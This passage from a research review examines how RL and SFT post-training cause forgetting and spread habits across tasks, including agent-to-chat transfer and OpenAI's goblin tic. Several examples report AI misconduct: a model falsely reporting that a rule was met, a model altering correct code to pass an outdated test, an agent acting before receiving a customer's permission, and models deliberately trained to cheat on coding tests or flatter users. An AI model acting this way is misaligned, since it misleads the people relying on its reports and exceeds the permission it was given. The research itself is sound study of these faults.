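*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the angle between gradients predicts damage. It gave a small model one update on math and then one on chat, measured the harm to math, and repeated this with different prompts. The gradients were aligned in nine of 16 repetitions, but the chat update still damaged math substantially in some of those. Alignment had a correlation of only −0.19 with damage. Damage was better predicted by how far the chat update reversed the math update's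 changes to the probabilities of individual tokens, with a correlation of 0.40, though the 95% interval was wide (0.05 to 0.69).

### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this explains much of why SFT makes models forget more than RL does. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on math, science questions or tool use, making dozens of versions with different settings. As the RL versions got better at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT versions that reached similar scores on the new task lost some of their old skills.

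An invented example shows why learning from its own answers keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose a model's answers to a question are 20% correct and terse, 30% correct and friendly, and 50% wrong. RL that rewards only correctness removes the wrong answers and ideally leaves the other two in the same proportion, at 40% terse and 60% friendly. SFT on examples that are all terse would produce 100% terse answers. Both models are now always right, but they have moved different distances from the original:

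$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p$ gives the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones. The divergence is 0.69 for the RL model and 1.61 for the SFT model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model.

This protection is weaker if the reward favours terse answers, for example through a length penalty. Staying close to the starting model would then limit the shift in style but not prevent it.

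To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many ways. KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

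SFT does not always cause more forgetting than RL. When the researchers used SFT to train the network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. In a separate test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

These experiments cast doubt on another common explanation, that RL leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a number format that rounds away very small changes. When they used a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and performance was the same. Rounding may also account for some of the sparsity reported in the two papers on orthogonal gradients.

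Chen and colleagues also attribute RL's lower forgetting to training on the model's own answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and RL caused less forgetting than SFT throughout. Removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference in most cases. With SFT, collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, but using correct answers that the starting model had written before training wasn't enough.

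A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that RL preserves old skills better than SFT when a model keeps them separate from the new task. They represented a model's behaviour as a probability curve with one hump for old skills and another for the new task. SFT took probability from the old hump as it learned, while RL mostly moved the new one. When the curve had only one hump, RL lost slightly more of the old skill than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64). By analogy, a model that already behaves differently in chat and agent work may be easier to train without damage, though the simulation involved no language model.

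### SFT on another model's outputs

Agent training often begins with SFT on transcripts of agent work. If another model writes the transcripts, the student learns that model's habits along with its solutions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, SFT on answers from a larger Llama model improved instruction following more than RL did, but it also caused more forgetting than SFT on the student's own answers.

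How much a model forgets depends partly on how well it matches the teacher, the model whose answers it trains on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen model and a Gemma model after SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model's forgetting was much broader. The Qwen student beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that was not part of its training. Part of the damage may come from a student copying an unfamiliar style of reasoning and using it badly. If so, a little training on the student's own earlier answers should restore much of the lost skill.

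The order of training also matters. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that SFT changes a model's weights much more than RL does, and suggests that SFT after RL overwrites what RL taught. A developer who added agent SFT to a finished chat model would run this risk. However, the size of the weight changes is only indirect evidence, because it predicted forgetting poorly in the image network.

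Some of the forgetting blamed on SFT may come from poorly chosen learning rates. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left SFT short of its best score on the new task, even with more training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes how general this tradeoff is. It cites earlier work in which lower learning rates preserved general skills with little loss on the new task, and notes that some researchers choose the learning rate only by how well the model learns the new task.

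### The limits of KL divergence as an explanation

Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on the new task, which is convenient because nobody has to list every old skill. But this may not work when the old and new tasks are very different. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that what limits forgetting is divergence on the old task:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

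Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token when the old model answers old questions. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the average reward could change by at most 0.16. That limit is high for such a small divergence, and the real change could be far smaller.

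A model's divergence from its starting point on new tasks can be a proxy for its divergence on old ones only if the tasks are similar enough. A shell session has little in common with a question about basil, so a model could diverge little on agent work and still diverge in chat. To study conversational defaults, researchers can instead measure divergence on ordinary conversations.

Luo and colleagues also show that a model trained with RL still forgets earlier tasks, though less than one trained with SFT. They trained a vision-language model on five reasoning tasks, one after another. With GSPO, an RL method closely related to GRPO, accuracy averaged 70.1% when they tested the model on each task right after training on it. By the end of the sequence, average accuracy on the same tasks had fallen to 55.9%. With SFT, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

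RL can cause forgetting within agent training too. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a long RL run on coding tasks in which the model stopped practising some tasks that it had largely mastered. After another 150 training steps, its average reward on one set of these had fallen by 0.10, to 0.85. The number of attempts that ended in malformed or cut-off output had risen from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each of those attempts scored −1, so the increase probably accounts for about 0.04 of the fall. The model was evidently getting worse at producing valid output as well as at fixing bugs. The usual training statistics didn't show the decline because they covered only the tasks still in use.

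Even divergence on old tasks may not track forgetting closely. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a small Qwen model on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with RL. The RL model kept more of its old skills than the SFT model, even though its outputs on old tasks had moved further from the original. It also kept more of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had used for the science task, 68% compared with 52%. This suggests that KL divergence is an incomplete explanation, though it is consistent with the formula above, which sets only an upper limit. The evidence comes from only one model, and RL started from weights that SFT had already changed.

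The difference between the two methods is less clear in released models. Harmon and colleagues examined nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair showing a model before and after a stage of training. Post-training usually caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means roughly 10% to 20% of answers went from right to wrong. The effects of SFT and RL were similar enough that the researchers grouped them together. This result doesn't refute the controlled experiments, because the released models differ in many ways besides the training method. But it suggests that complete training recipes often avoid the severe losses found when researchers train a model on one narrow task after another.

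### Which results include conversation

Most of this research tests whether answers are correct. The table shows how close each experiment comes to ordinary chat.

| Source | Training | What the tests covered | Conversation included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | SFT and RL on reasoning | Math, science, logic and code benchmarks | No |
| Ding and colleagues | RL on four subjects | Benchmarks, including creative writing | No |
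| Shenfeld and colleagues | SFT and RL, including tool use | Knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks | No |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT and RL on three tasks | Benchmarks, including two for safety | No, though safety tests bear on refusing |
| Luo and colleagues | SFT and RL on image reasoning | Image and document benchmarks | No |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released models' own recipes | Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | No |
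| *Arctic-SWE* | Agent RL on coding | Earlier coding tasks | No |
| Lin and colleagues | RL on four domains, including chat | Benchmarks and open-ended prompts | Yes |

In this section, only the coding run involved agent training, and only the experiments by Lin and colleagues included open-ended chat. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on equal amounts of math, code, instruction following and chat. Its chat score, from one benchmark of difficult user requests and one of creative writing, rose from 0.639 to 0.690, but its code score fell from 0.331 to 0.260, even though the training included code.

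A smaller model in the same research shows some evidence of negative transfer to chat. It scored clearly lower on chat after training on all four domains together than after training on chat alone. Some of the gap may be due to dilution, as with math earlier. The other domains didn't include agent tasks, and the scores measured the overall quality of answers, not their length or tone.

*CapTrack* (2026) looks more directly at how answers change. After SFT on specialist material, models' coverage of what a good answer should contain fell by 0.9% for Qwen, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. Preference tuning generally did less damage than SFT across the abilities tested. The changes in default behaviour were the most pronounced of those measured and the easiest for users to notice. If agent training has a similar effect, a developer who checks only benchmark accuracy could miss much of the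 change that users would notice.

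## What agent training carries over to tasks it did not include

Agent training leaves out many tasks, including ordinary conversation. Few researchers have tested how it affects conversation, but several have trained a model on one kind of agent work and tested it on another. Useful working habits often carry over, but so do habits that suit only the original task, and these can do great damage in a new one.

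### Office tasks that improved coding

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office and general computing tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers, files and command lines, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls.

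The original model rarely completed such tasks, so training began with SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model. RL then rewarded the model by the fraction of a task's criteria that the final files met. An attempt that met fewer than half could instead receive a minimum score for effort: 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. This minimum encouraged the model to act whether or not acting helped. For example, an attempt that met one criterion in ten, made six calls and finished normally would score 0.35 instead of 0.10.

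The trained model improved on new office tasks and on all five outside benchmarks:

| Test | What it covers | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | The same kind of office work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
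| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real code | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The training used no tasks or graders from the five outside benchmarks, and their scores did not influence the reward, the training settings or the choice of checkpoint. Toolathlon is the least independent of the five, because Mehta and colleagues reused some of its tools and considered its scores when they chose the base model and the teacher. The coding result is the strongest evidence of transfer, although the training included command-line work, which coding agents also do. The experiment can't separate the effects of SFT and RL, so some of the gains may come from imitating Kimi K2.6. The results are from a single training run.

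*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined 103 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. The trained model was better at choosing its next goal, using what it had found, keeping to the original requirements and checking its results. In one office task, every course in a timetable had to be at second-year level. The original model noted this rule, broke it while fixing an overloaded semester, and then reported that all the courses complied. The trained model kept to the rule and moved another course. In a coding task, the original model wrote correct code but changed it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model recognized that the test was outdated.

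Counts from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks show the same pattern. The share of attempts that ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, even though running tests was not part of the reward. However, the 103 pairs exclude every task on which training made the result worse, and there was no control run to show whether other training would have helped as much.

### A household game that disrupted customer service

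Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* that training on one agent task worsened performance on another. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts at a task and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. The teacher had already learned the game through RL. After training, the student's accuracy on τ²-bench had fallen from 41.5% to 6.6%.

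In ReAct, a common pattern for agents, the agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. An agent in ALFWorld learns what it needs by acting. For example, when it opens a drawer, the game lists the contents. But a customer-service agent must sometimes stop and wait for a person to reply, and the student often failed to. In one conversation, it asked for the customer's user ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID from the tool's description. The lookup failed. The customer never saw the question because τ²-bench doesn't deliver text that accompanies a tool call.

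After the ALFWorld training, the student made a tool call in 94.3% of the turns in which it asked for something, up from 0.04%. In 55.8% of conversations, it acted on information or permission that it had requested but not yet received. The teacher, which scored 46.0% on τ²-bench, almost never did this, so a developer who tested only the teacher would have missed the fault. The fault arose when the teacher's corrections in one setting changed the student's behaviour in another.

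Kong and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving some tokens out of the training. They scored each token the student wrote with two copies of the teacher, one from before its RL on ALFWorld and one from after:

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{after}} - \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

Here the two $p$ terms are the probabilities that the two copies assign to the token, given everything before it. If RL cuts the teacher's probability for a token from 20% to 2%, $\Delta$ is about −2.3. Strongly negative values mark tokens that RL made the teacher much less likely to produce. In an attempt of 1,000 tokens, the method drops the 50 with the lowest values and trains on the other 950.

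Selective distillation aims to teach the student what RL made the teacher more likely to do, without also teaching it to suppress everything that happened to be useless in ALFWorld. After 20 training updates, the student scored 11.5% on τ²-bench with ordinary distillation and 29.9% with the selective version. The share of requests that came with a tool call fell from 97.1% to 24.3%. Dropping a random 5% of tokens did not protect the student in the same way.

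Ignoring the markers that open and close a tool call did not fix the problem, and accuracy on τ²-bench ended at 4.9%. About 98% of the tokens that the successful method dropped were ordinary text outside tool calls. The harmful habit evidently depended on how the student reasoned before acting as well as on the tool call itself.

The repair only partly restored the student's starting score of 41.5%. The repaired student also solved fewer ALFWorld tasks, 76.6% compared with 85.9% for a variant that dropped the tokens whose probability had changed least. Kong and colleagues compared cut-offs by their effect on τ²-bench, so 5% may not be the right amount for other pairs of tasks.

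Adding a customer-service teacher worked better, raising τ²-bench accuracy to 68.9% with little loss on ALFWorld. But when the second teacher taught math with a code interpreter, τ²-bench accuracy was only 34.0%, and a quarter of requests still came with a tool call. Varied training didn't fully prevent these problems in a setting it left out, and the same may be true of chat.

### Gains elsewhere are usually small

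In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models in one of five text environments each and tested them in the other four. The 7-billion-parameter version gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. Of its 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and five fell.

The largest drop followed training on BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. The model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide in the same way. *Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar pattern in visual tasks, where the largest losses occur when training teaches a default strategy that is wrong for the new task.

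Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses to be the rule. They used RL to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one of four environments at a time, starting from two different checkpoints. One of these had received an SFT warm-up on several environments. From that checkpoint, all 12 scores in environments outside the RL training fell. The two studies share two environments, which allows a rough comparison:

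| Model | WebShop score after training on ALFWorld | ALFWorld score after training on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, in Xi and colleagues | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama without SFT warm-up, in Liu and colleagues | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama with SFT warm-up, in Liu and colleagues | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The starting points may explain part of the difference. Llama could hardly use WebShop until Liu and colleagues trained it there with 20 steps of RL, so ALFWorld training may have overwritten a new, fragile skill. That wouldn't explain the fall in the right-hand column, and the models and training settings also differed.

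Liu and colleagues looked for features of an environment that limit the losses. The better environments gave the agent more text to read at each step and required longer plans. Realism did not explain the difference, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld's lifelike household. Four environments are too few to establish that text and planning matter, so Liu and colleagues tested the amount of text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training attempts. This raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, probably because the added details made it harder for the model to rely on fixed patterns.

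The SFT warm-up helped the model retain skills through later RL in the environments it covered, but made retention worse in Sokoban, which it left out. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score rose by 2% without the warm-up and fell by 36% with it. If conversational ability responds the same way, SFT on agent transcripts alone could make it more likely to degrade during later RL.

SFT also seems to make a model depend more on the environments it was trained in. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model kept 96% of its tool-use accuracy in a new domain after RL, but only 72% after SFT. Before either kind of training, the model kept 91%, although its accuracy was much lower to begin with.

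Training on several environments at once generally helps. *AgentRL* (2025) finds that agents trained on a single task do well only on that task, while joint training produces broader skill without lowering the best scores. This may be because the model learns to use its context as a cue for how to act. *OpenVisTool* (2026) gives a small-scale example, in which a model trained on five kinds of visual task learned which way of using tools suited which input and scored higher on average than any model trained on one kind.

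### Separating skill from manner

Some of what carries over is skill that makes success more likely, such as planning or recovering from an error. The rest is manner, or how the model works when several approaches would succeed: how long it reasons, whether it uses a tool, and when it acts without waiting. Improved skill would generally be welcome in chat, but conversational defaults are mostly a matter of manner.

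Training on agent tasks can change a model's manner along with its ability, even when the reward doesn't target manner. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks using RL alone. It solved more tasks on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including some in software environments that were not part of its training. It also worked more briefly, although the reward did not penalize length.

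The table puts this run beside the others. Each row compares the same model before and after training.

| Training | Test | Change in skill | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Coding | Keeps to requirements while fixing other problems | Runs formal tests about twice as often |
| Coding | Larger coding tasks | Implements more of the stated requirements | Median steps per task fall from 150 to 98 |
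| Math with a code interpreter | ALFWorld | Accuracy rises from 12.9% to 40.2%, with fewer repeated actions | Tool calls per attempt rise from 13 to 19 |
| Math without tools | Math with tools available | Accuracy rises from 16.7% to 38.0% | Attempts that try a tool fall from 70.4% to 14.4% |
| ALFWorld | Customer service | Accuracy falls from 41.5% to 6.6% | Acts before the customer has replied |

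The last three rows come from the distillation experiments by Kong and colleagues. The row on math without tools shows most clearly that a model can score better while working very differently. On one problem about drawing marbles from an urn, both models got 190, but the original model wrote code to search for the answer, while the trained student simplified the algebra by hand.

Agent training changes different models' manner in different ways. Training on coding made one model briefer, while training on math with a code interpreter made another keep acting for longer. Results on checking also vary. The model trained on office work tested its code more often, but Xi and colleagues found that overconfidence and a failure to verify accounted for over 10% of their agents' errors in every environment. The effects depend on the tasks, the reward and the training method, so these results give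 no reason to expect that agent training in general makes a model terse, cautious or pushy.

None of these tests is an unrelated chat turn. Even τ²-bench, which includes conversation, gives the agent tools and a job to finish.

### Studies that also test instructions or chat

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, come closer by testing instruction following throughout a sequence of training stages. They trained one model on math, then web search, then e-commerce, and finally on instruction following itself. IFEval and IF-Bench both check whether answers obey explicit instructions:

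| Score | Start | After math | After search | After e-commerce | After instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search questions** | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| **IFEval** | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |
| **IF-Bench** | 14.4 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 30.8 |

Over the two agent stages, search and e-commerce, the IFEval score fell by 2 points and the IF-Bench score rose by about 2. Training on e-commerce erased nearly everything the model had learned about search. Agent training can therefore severely damage another agent skill while barely changing instruction following. Xi and colleagues saw little forgetting when they trained on environments one after another, perhaps because they used only RL, whereas both agent stages here began with SFT.

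The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger problem with instructions in coding agents. It says RL tends to make a model stop following constraints in the system prompt unless training also covers them. Over half of the agent tasks earned no reward because the model had broken such a constraint before its code could count toward the reward. Laguna's developers added invented system prompts to the training tasks and used a judge model to check each requirement. The model then followed instructions better and solved a larger share of the coding tasks.

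In an additional experiment, Chen and colleagues measured open-ended chat, but the models had been trained on instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game instead of agent work. They used AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. SFT lowered the win rate in all six combinations of model and task. After SFT on the arithmetic game, Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero, while RL on the same game left it at 42.0%. No RL run changed the win rate by more than 2 points. This suggests that RL on narrow tasks can leave the overall quality of chat intact, but the length or tone of replies could still change without affecting the win rate.

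### Why a stable average can hide a change

Researchers have tried to protect general ability since the early days of agent training. *AgentTuning* (2023), which describes itself as the first attempt to fine-tune language models on transcripts from several agent tasks, mixed those transcripts with general instruction data. The resulting models handled unfamiliar agent tasks and stayed good at general language tasks. But "general ability" usually means knowledge and reasoning. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), for instance, uses five benchmarks of common sense, science, broad knowledge and school math to test for forgetting after agent fine-tuning.

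Such benchmarks give correct answers the same mark whatever their style, as with the two answers about the basil plant. If a model's share of friendly replies fell from 60% to 10% while it still answered 80% of questions correctly, its score would stay at 80%. Adding more questions would make that score more precise but wouldn't reveal the drop in friendliness.

Instruction-following tests have a different limitation. They don't measure a model's defaults, because the prompts specify what it should do. A model could write exactly three paragraphs every time a prompt requires it and still have switched from prose to bullet points when no format is specified.

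An average score can hide a change in chat style even when one of the benchmarks measures it. If nine accuracy benchmarks each rise by half a point and a chat-style benchmark falls by 4.5 points, the average of the ten stays the same.

The training may also change the choices that these tests do not measure. Wang and colleagues took text from their model after its math stage and checked whether later checkpoints would still pick the same tokens. They nearly always did where the earlier model's confidence had been high, and most of the changes came at the few points where it had been low. In conversation, such points could include how to open a reply or whether to end with a question, but the experiment tested only the model's earlier output, not chat.

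*CapTrack* gives an example from training on legal material. It measures what a model can do separately from what it does by default, which includes length, hedging and formatting. After training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its verbosity measure worsened by 4.3% and its robustness across languages by 16.4%.

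## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond its own setting

Agent training could make a model's chat answers shorter or more heavily formatted, but so could many other parts of post-training, which makes it hard to prove that these habits spread from agent work. A stranger habit was easier to trace. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins in unrelated answers, and because very little in post-training should favour goblins, the company could trace the habit to one reward. Its April 2026 account is the best-documented case of a rewarded habit spreading beyond its own setting in a released model.

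### The goblin case

OpenAI first counted ChatGPT's uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher had come across both words a few times and asked for them to be included in the company's check on verbal tics. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases caused little concern at the time.

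Creature mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they clustered in responses to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

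OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during RL that contained creature words with answers that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt. But the reward applied only there, and mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. A habit can grow by the same proportion everywhere and still be concentrated in one place. If training multiplied both rates by five, for example, goblins might go from appearing in 2% of Nerdy answers to 10%, but only from 0.03% to 0.13% of the others. OpenAI concluded, without a control run, that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

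The goblin habit began in personality training and later appeared in a coding agent. This shows how a rewarded habit can spread, but is not evidence that habits spread from agent work to chat. Beam's needless questions in chat are a more relevant example because they appeared after tool-use training.

### Reused outputs keep a habit going

Developers often save a model's answers and use them as SFT examples for later models. OpenAI thinks this created a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some playful answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins more often, its answers went into SFT data, and the next round of SFT strengthened the habit. SFT teaches a tic in whatever contexts the saved examples contain, so the habit no longer depends on the original prompt or reward.

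The history of GPT-5.5 fits this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside its Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

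Habits could spread the same way in agent training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection often drew SFT examples from older checkpoints, and the final model also trained on answers sampled from its agent and conversation teachers. Reflection filtered much of this data, but filtering removes only the faults someone thought to look for.

### How fast a rewarded habit grows

Reflection also derived an equation, inspired by population genetics, for how common a behaviour becomes during GRPO. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the model's attempts end with a bulleted summary, and these attempts score on average $g$ standard deviations above the others in their group. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so the mean advantage is $g(1-\pi)$ for attempts with the summary and $-g\pi$ for those without it.

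Each kind of attempt gains or loses weight in proportion to how common it is and to its mean advantage. The summary gains $\kappa\eta\,\pi\,g(1-\pi)$ per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for how fast the training recipe learns. The alternative loses the same amount. The gap between them is the log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which grows by the gain and the loss together:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

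Here $t$ counts batches, and the sign of $g$ determines whether the behaviour grows or shrinks.

Log-odds are hard to picture, so it helps to convert the equation back to prevalence. A small change in $L$ changes $\pi$ by $\pi(1-\pi)$ times as much, which brings in the same factor a second time:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \pi(1-\pi)\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta g\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$$

The squares make a rare habit very slow to grow. With the same reward advantage, the speeds compare as follows:

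| Share of attempts with the habit | $\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$ | Speed compared with a 2% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00038 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.0256 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 163 |
| 80% | 0.0256 | 67 |

If $g$ stays constant, a habit takes nearly four times as long to go from 2% to 20% as from 20% to 80%. A developer who checks early in the run could therefore see almost no sign of the habit and be surprised by how common it is later.

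The equation also suggests why the feedback loop matters. If reused answers raise a habit from 2% to 20% before the next RL run starts, a reward that still favours it will increase it 67 times as fast as it would have at 2%. Removing the reward doesn't reverse the increase, because a habit with no advantage or disadvantage stays at the level SFT left it. That is a good reason to clean the data as well, as OpenAI did.

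Some of the evidence for the equation is indirect, because it concerns gains in reward rather than habits. Reflection used the same reasoning to predict how much the reward would rise, based on how widely scores vary within each group at the start. It fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one run and compared predictions with results across 318 runs, finding a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best score among several attempts at each task. For habits, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements from before RL and the same constant.

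These forecasts need only a few dozen scored groups of attempts, so a developer can make them before paying for the full run. Reflection used them to choose filters and reward changes that would counter the habits of using heavy templates and unnecessary Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bullets and bold type).

### Growth on prompts where nothing rewards the habit

The growth equation describes the prompts on which the reward applies. For the goblins, those are the prompts with the Nerdy personality, and the equation has no term for the other 97.5% of responses. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use an existing formula that does include other prompts:

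$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \text{Cov}_{y'}\big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

The left side is how fast response $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes more probable. The right side adds up contributions from the $N$ training prompts $x'$, where $r$ is the reward for a response $y'$. $K$ is the dot product of two gradients, and it is large when the weight changes that favour $y'$ on $x'$ also favour $y$ on $x$. Training on $x'$ therefore makes $y$ more probable if the weight changes that favour high-reward responses to $x'$ also favour $y$.

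Agent training doesn't include unrelated chat turns, so any change in how the model answers them must come from training on other prompts. If each prompt had its own weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts, and training on one couldn't change the answer to another.

Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8. An imperfect checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while in others all 64 shared the same one. Before RL, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. RL cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, because the checker penalized that answer on the other 63. When all the problems shared a wrong answer, the figure ended at 16.0%, though the ten runs varied too much to show a clear rise. With a learning rate three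 times as high, the figure rose by about 60 percentage points. In a control with separate weights for each problem, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

Prompts that penalize a habit can thus suppress it elsewhere, which may be part of the reason most accidental habits never become a problem. But a math checker that grades only the final number gives the same score whether or not the answer mentions goblins, and a test suite gives the same score however the agent words its report. Prompts graded this way neither encourage nor discourage the habit, so little may counteract a reward on a small part of the training data. Extending the multiplication result to conversation is an inference, since the network in the experiment had only about 100,000 parameters.

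### Prompts close to the default spread more

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly tested what determines whether a habit stays limited to the prompt it was trained with. They used SFT to teach two small models four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, praising the user's solution, and cheating on coding tests. For each habit and model, they did 15 separate training runs, each with a different system prompt, which produced 120 trained models. They then tested every trained model under the other prompts as well as its own.

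The researchers measured how narrow a habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before this training, they had also recorded the model's internal states on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and compared them with its states when no system prompt was added. The further a prompt moved the model from this default state, the more the habit was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

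Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when nobody tells it otherwise, which also influences how it behaves under other prompts. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared part, and the habit spreads. "You are a helpful assistant" is such a prompt. The table compares ordinary training under it with training that also penalized any departure from the original model's answers under the default prompt:

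| Model | Training | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only under the default prompt, yet it kept goblins out of answers under many other prompts, as expected if the prompts share a persona. The researchers found similar evidence when they replaced some of a trained model's internal states with those of the original model. Narrow habits depended more on the states at the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the states at the markers that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

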